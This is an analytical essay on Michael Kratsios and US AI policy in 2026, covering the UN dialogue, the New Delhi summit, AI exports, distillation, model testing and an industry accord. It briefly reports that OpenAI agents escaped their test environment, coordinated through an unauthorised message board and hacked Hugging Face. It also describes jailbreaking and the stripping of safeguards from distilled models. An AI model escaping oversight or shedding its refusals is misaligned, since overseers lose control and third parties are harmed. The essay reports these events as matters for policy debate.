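Eight days after the vote, Kratsios gave the fullest statement of his view at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where he led the American delegation. He complained that the UN Dialogue and similar forums maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". He said the danger is that AI will follow the path of nuclear power, which could have been a foundation for abundance but went largely unused for decades.

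The comparison has some force, because leaving a useful technology unused also leads to deaths and financial losses, which are harder to see than an accident. But accidents such as Chernobyl created much of the fear of nuclear power, so someone who favours safety rules could conclude that an industry keeps the public's permission to operate by preventing an early disaster. Kratsios came close to this view when he named a lack of trust as one of the two main obstacles to AI adoption in America and said that frameworks to "safeguard the public interest" were necessary to earn that trust. The other obstacle was regulatory uncertainty, for which he again recommended sector-specific rules.

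He then argued that "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", serve as excuses for bureaucracy and centralisation, and that measures taken in the name of safety make tyrannical control more likely. The worry about tyranny has some basis, because an authority that could decide who may train or run advanced AI would be useful to anyone who wanted to suppress dissent, and authoritarian governments have votes at the UN. That is a reason to be careful about what powers an international body gets, but it does not show that people who worry about safety are looking for an excuse, and it hardly applies to a panel that can only publish reports.

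Sierra Leone's foreign minister had argued the opposite to the Security Council in September. He said a few countries and private companies already hold immense power over AI, and he wanted global governance to limit it. Kratsios talked in New Delhi about the tyranny governments might impose, but did not discuss how much power AI companies might hold.

Kratsios also said that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and isolates developing countries. The claim about established companies extends his argument about American start-ups to the rest of the world. Yet he told the same audience that the four largest American AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. Compared with that spending, the cost of complying with safety rules is probably a small barrier for a newcomer who wants to compete with them at the frontier. The extra obstacles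 he listed for developing countries were a lack of finance and a lack of technical skill, neither of which comes from safety regulation.

Kratsios was probably right that many governments care more about getting AI than about restraining it, but many of them look to the UN to help them get it. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. At the February vote, Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that would include poorer countries fairly. It also regretted that the Americans had forced a vote.

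### Local rules and cross-border harms

Kratsios told the summit that AI governance must serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people, and so it must be local". Local governance works well for AI in schools, hospitals and courts, where countries have different laws and values. It is poorly suited to harms that cross borders, such as cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, because a country with excellent rules can still be harmed by a model released elsewhere.

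Renan Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington research group, conceded to NBC that nobody wants a burdensome global bureaucracy and that the United States had successfully built smaller coalitions. But he expected AI problems to cross borders more often as the technology improves. Spain's representative went further after the February vote, saying that AI creates an interdependence "that demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself".

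The administration's alternative is cooperation with chosen partners. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips and other materials for AI. It had 24 members by the end of June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. The alliance can protect supply chains, but it leaves out China, which the administration approached separately in talks later that year. The UN panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Rules for the most powerful systems would achieve little unless both countries took part.

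By "local", Kratsios evidently means national, because at home he was working to override state AI laws. His objection to a patchwork of state rules applies even more to the rules of nearly 200 countries, so it supports some international alignment. One of the Dialogue's official topics is how to make countries' approaches compatible. Kratsios could reply that Americans elect Congress and not the UN, which is a real difference, but he did not address the tension.

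### Sovereignty through American technology

Kratsios used much of his New Delhi speech to sell American AI. He said that no country can realistically build everything AI needs by itself, and that countries that try will fall behind in the meantime. He said "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best technology available, which he said is American, while a country's own companies catch up.

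He is surely right that most countries cannot be self-sufficient in AI, and a government without useful AI may lose independence in other ways. His critics worry about depending on a foreign supplier. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told the summit that every government and hospital needs control of "the turn-on and turn-off button", because a foreign supplier could withdraw its service at any time (Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Mensch has a commercial interest in this worry because he sells a European alternative. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has less of a commercial interest, told Nolan that relying on a trustworthy partner is fine, but that countries should prepare a "Plan B" if they see signs that a partner is untrustworthy. Europeans had recently seen Trump try to acquire Greenland.

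Kratsios anticipated the objection and said the United States was not pursuing "vendor-lock-in", meaning dependence on a supplier that is hard to leave. He said American companies would build infrastructure that the buyer would then own ("They build it; it's yours"). Countries could adapt American open-source models to their own languages and culture, and encryption would help them keep sensitive data at home and under their control.

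These are useful protections, and the one about open models is the strongest. A country that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if relations with Washington worsen. But a data centre needs replacement chips, and owning one doesn't entitle a country to the next frontier model, which companies usually keep on their own servers. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised said that many Pax Silica members sought reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. Some participants said that companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable.

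Kratsios also contrasted American exports with "imposing global standards". Yet he wanted the United States to set "the gold standard for AI", and leadership in standards is part of what the administration means by AI dominance. A ministry that builds its services on American chips and models also adopts their technical interfaces, security practices and some of their makers' decisions about what a model may do. Buyers choose these terms, whereas a majority of other countries might impose a global rule on them. But buyers are less free to change their choice later if switching is expensive.

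### The export program and the New Delhi measures

The American AI Exports Program puts this argument into practice. Trump ordered it in July 2025, and the Commerce Department runs it. Through the program, the government helps groups of companies sell foreign buyers the American AI stack, a package of chips, data centres, models and applications.

Kratsios presented the program as a break with the Biden administration's "diffusion" rule, which he said had "prevented AI exports" and put partners such as India in a second tier. "Prevented" is too strong, because the rule capped how many advanced chips most countries could buy and largely spared close allies. But India did have reason to resent its place. Trump's repeal of the rule did not end chip controls. The Commerce Department was still tightening them in November 2026 (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*),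 so a foreign buyer's access to American chips still depends partly on decisions in Washington.

In New Delhi Kratsios announced several measures to support the program:

- A National Champions Initiative would bring partner countries' own technology companies into the American stack.
- An AI Agent Standards Initiative would develop open, secure, industry-led standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.
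- Four US agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, and a new World Bank fund would help developing countries pay.
- A Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would send technical volunteers to help buyers put AI to use in public services.

Kratsios gave no budget or deadline for any of these initiatives. The finance and the volunteers at least correspond to the obstacles he had identified for developing countries. The agent standards concern a question he had discussed with Congress a month earlier, and they extend his preference for voluntary standards to systems that will often operate across borders. Their reach may be limited, since participants in the July discussion thought the United States and China might split over standards for agents.

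By July 2026 the export program had received 78 applications from sellers, three times what officials had expected (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). Officials also warned that the Commerce and State departments lacked the staff for the work. In November, Commerce selected 33 consortia anchored by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, 2026). The selected groups get priority in export reviews (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). By then the administration had renamed the program American SI Exports, for "Super Intelligence".

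Selection is an early step. Companies could not apply for help with specific foreign deals until November 30, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). The numbers so far therefore measure how keen American firms are to sell, and give little indication of whether other countries will buy or will feel more sovereign if they do. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned that officials might approve deals that the industry would have pursued anyway, and the inclusion of companies as large as Microsoft does not resolve that concern. They urged officials to use the program as a tool of foreign policy.

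### The New Delhi declaration

Kratsios told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", but the United States still signed its closing declaration. The Indian government released the text late on Saturday, February 21, with the United States, China, Russia and the European Union among the signatories (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). Some reporters had concluded from his remark that the United States would stay out, which was a fair guess after Paris. Common Dreams wrote that Washington "apparently" would not be among the signatories.

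The signatories promised very little. They "take note" of a series of projects, nearly all of which they describe as voluntary or non-binding, and agree to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. MeriTalk observed that this language fits the Trump administration's positions. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on severe risks from AI, complained to Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with great urgency in the corridors, but none of this appeared in the official outcome.

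Kratsios had accepted a similar bargain in 2020, when the United States joined the Global Partnership on AI after making sure that the partnership could not set rules. But the UN panel cannot set rules either, and the United States had voted against it nine days before the declaration came out. The lack of binding power therefore cannot fully explain why the United States treated the two differently. A more likely reason is that the declaration required nothing further from Washington, whereas the panel will publish annual findings by experts the United States does not choose, for a forum whose leaders hope to agree on priorities for governing AI.

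## Model testing and security policy under Kratsios, April to December 2026

Two months after warning the New Delhi summit against focusing on speculative risks, Kratsios signed a memorandum on "adversarial distillation", an AI danger he considered real. He sent it to the heads of federal departments and agencies on April 23, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*.

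### Distillation and stripped safeguards

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model a huge number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation is adversarial when a rival does it secretly and without permission.

Kratsios alleged that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were running such campaigns against American frontier models on an industrial scale. Asia Times quotes him as saying they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection". They also used jailbreaking, which is writing prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

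Kratsios named no companies (Defense One, 2026), but in February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may be hard to distinguish from heavy use by ordinary customers. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee that month. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the firms they accused, but Kratsios said the government had evidence too.

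His first objection, a commercial one, was that distilled models can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, though he conceded that they "do not replicate the full performance of the original". His second objection, quoted by ASIS International, was that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models" and remove mechanisms meant to keep a model ideologically neutral.

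AI safety researchers also worry about stripped safeguards. A company may train its model to refuse to help with a cyberattack, but a copy can pick up much of the skill without the refusals. Kratsios evidently thinks safeguards inside a model matter, though he directed the memorandum at foreign copiers, and his Action Plan had put no general duty on American developers to build safeguards. His argument also applies to the American open models he had recommended in New Delhi to other countries, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing.

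The memorandum doesn't order much. Kratsios committed the government to sharing intelligence about the campaigns with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold the perpetrators accountable, according to The Next Web. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a stronger bill, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes. The bill would require officials to assess the attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow them to impose sanctions.

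### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The Action Plan had been strictest on synthetic DNA and RNA. OSTP followed up with a *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which it lists as the sixth in its series of science and technology memoranda.

Laboratories can order custom-made genetic material from commercial suppliers. Some suppliers screen orders by checking what is being bought and who is buying it, so they can refuse to sell dangerous sequences to people with no legitimate scientific use for them. The risk, which is severe, is that someone buys the parts of a dangerous virus and assembles them. The Center for Health Security (2025) argues that AI makes this risk worse by helping more people design such viruses.

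A Biden-era predecessor to the policy was OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which officials presented as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that anyone who took federal money for life-science research had to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screened orders. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

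A condition on federal funding doesn't cover buyers who take no federal money. The Center for Health Security noted in 2025 that screening was still voluntary for suppliers, and that some skipped it to save money. This put suppliers that did screen at a cost disadvantage. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* asks Congress to close the gap by law. Its supporters include the heads of major AI companies, AI sceptics and safety organisations.

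Screening DNA orders suits Kratsios's general approach better than most safety measures do. It puts the duty on companies that sell DNA, requires nothing new of AI developers, and works whether the customer designed the sequence with AI or copied it from a journal. It would not help much with an AI system that escapes human control, since there may be no purchase to inspect.

### The June order on frontier models

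On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which dealt directly with frontier models (Federal Register, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after the White House had invited AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

Officials had 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework for the companies that build such models. Under the framework, a developer can:

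- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered one
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
- work with officials to choose the partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure

Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Developers can decline to take part, and those that do take part have no duty under the order to withhold a model after a worrying result. In practice the government can apply more pressure than these terms suggest, as it did in 2026 when it delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

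The order's benchmarks cover cyber capabilities but not biological weapons or a model's tendency to evade human control. It does not require companies to report incidents. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but companies would share information with it voluntarily.

The lead agencies must consult Kratsios, as Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, on both the testing process and the framework. The NSA director must also consult him about which models are covered. Trump's order gives OSTP, which Kratsios directs, no task of its own. In January Kratsios had complained of an overemphasis on evaluating a handful of frontier models, and five months later the president ordered a new process for evaluating those models. The order is therefore better evidence of a change in the administration's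 policy than of a change in Kratsios's own view.

### Who runs the testing centre

In April, the administration hired a director for CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, and fired that person within days. The next head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason.

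Kratsios may have helped run the centre for much of this period. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on October 12 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited him and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to co-manage it about six months earlier. The source was an unnamed senior Commerce official. The April invitation doesn't show how Kratsios responded, so it would be unfair to blame him for the turnover of directors on this evidence.

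Kratsios testified to the House Science Committee on July 22, a day after Collins reported Fall's resignation. OpenAI had just admitted losing control of a model, which then hacked Hugging Face, a host of open-source AI models. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had sponsored a bill to put CAISI into law, asked whether it had enough money. Kratsios answered that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said the government struggles to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry, and he wanted an organisation that could bring in talented people for "tours of duty".

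This answer was warmer than his earlier ones. He spoke of "the important work of testing and evaluation of these models", whereas a year earlier he had wanted NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to go "back to basics". He defended a tight budget at the same hearing. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported him as saying that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

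The sums under discussion were small by the standards of the AI industry. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years. Obernolte's bill would provide $20 million a year, though he thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million. He had proposed an amendment with the higher figure but withdrew it, saying it was too early to know the right amount. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

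By October the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, cited two former officials who said the administration had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office, which the story did not name. The two accounts differ slightly and rest on anonymous sources, but they agree that control was moving towards the White House.

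Critics fear that political officials could alter or withhold the centre's findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that the hope is to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. The worry applies especially to Kratsios because his main job is to promote American AI. Congress faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which it broke up in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

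Others think a position closer to the president could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a case, because the centre was weak under the existing arrangement and doesn't have much influence to lose. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and the head of its parent institute is also its acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August, two months before the reported move.

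However, only Congress can appropriate the money, and the allocation was still $10 million in November. The halt in publication is the more serious problem. Kratsios told Congress in January that testing makes people more willing to use AI, but secret tests can't do much to reassure the public, though they may help the NSA protect a power grid. If Kratsios has the influence over CAISSI that the October report describes, getting it to publish again would be the easiest way to answer the critics.

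### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 the White House presented an accord with industry and an executive order on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

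Trump signed the accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI had become part of SpaceX. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised to put "robust internal controls" in place and work with an independent external auditor, who would judge whether the controls worked. Each company would also set up a board committee to evaluate the reports of its internal and external auditors.

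So the auditors' reports would go to the company's own directors. An outside audit can still help, because directors who have read a bad report will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know. But Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it, and the signatories were already doing some of what they promised. According to the text, though, turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time.

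Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. By early November, the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

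Trump had also promised to name someone to oversee the accord. In October he made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI "czar" to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the American lead. Clayton heads a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Kratsios's formal relation to the Force is unclear. If the reports about CAISSI are right, Kratsios gained influence over model testing in the same month that Trump gave Clayton the wider coordinating job.

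He may also have a part in the administration's next statement on AI risk. The White House told the AP that Trump has commissioned a report on the subject from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). OSTP's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes PCAST as a group of leading figures in science and technology who advise the president. Executive Order 14177, with which Trump founded the council in January 2025, made the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology one of its two co-chairs. If that is still the case, Kratsios will help oversee the report. It does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

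### The Security Council again, and an agreement with China

Kratsios made his most relevant public remarks of the autumn on September 23, when he returned to the UN Security Council. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The UN's scientific panel, which the United States had voted against in February, had just described in detail how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face.

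Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Council for safeguards. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and he wanted common standards for testing models and for dealing with loss of control. Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI". Kratsios replied that such worries about AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

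Here Kratsios argued against a pause and a global regulator but did not address the danger itself. In January he had warned Congress against regulating hypothetical harms. That objection was weaker by September, because AI agents had by then escaped a test and attacked a real company. The incident was far from a catastrophe, and someone could acknowledge it and still oppose both measures. But they would need to propose an alternative, and Kratsios had no specific answer to Amodei's request for common standards.

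He does not appear to have said anything since about how likely or how serious he thinks severe AI risk is. In October he gave a long interview to the economist Tyler Cowen for the New York Times. The claims that Donovan (2026) criticized in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* were about science policy, including a slowdown in science, a bigger role for the private sector, and the need for scientists to adapt to AI. The PCAST report could eventually force him to be more specific.

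During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington the week of the Council meeting, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Trump was lukewarm about going further, asking reporters why he would "want to do anything" since the United States was ahead.

An agreement like this doesn't conflict with Kratsios's objections, because two governments can talk about an incident without creating an international body or giving other countries a vote, and either can walk away. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, had made a similar distinction in June. According to Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the administration opposed frameworks from international governing bodies but was still talking with allies about coordinated responses to some security threats.

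The agreement fits less well with his claim in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local". Washington and Beijing need a channel for incidents only because an AI system in one country can do harm in another, as his critics had been saying. Even a channel requires some agreement on what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it. Kratsios could accept such rules between two governments and still oppose a UN regulator, but he would have to give up the idea that each country can govern AI entirely by itself.
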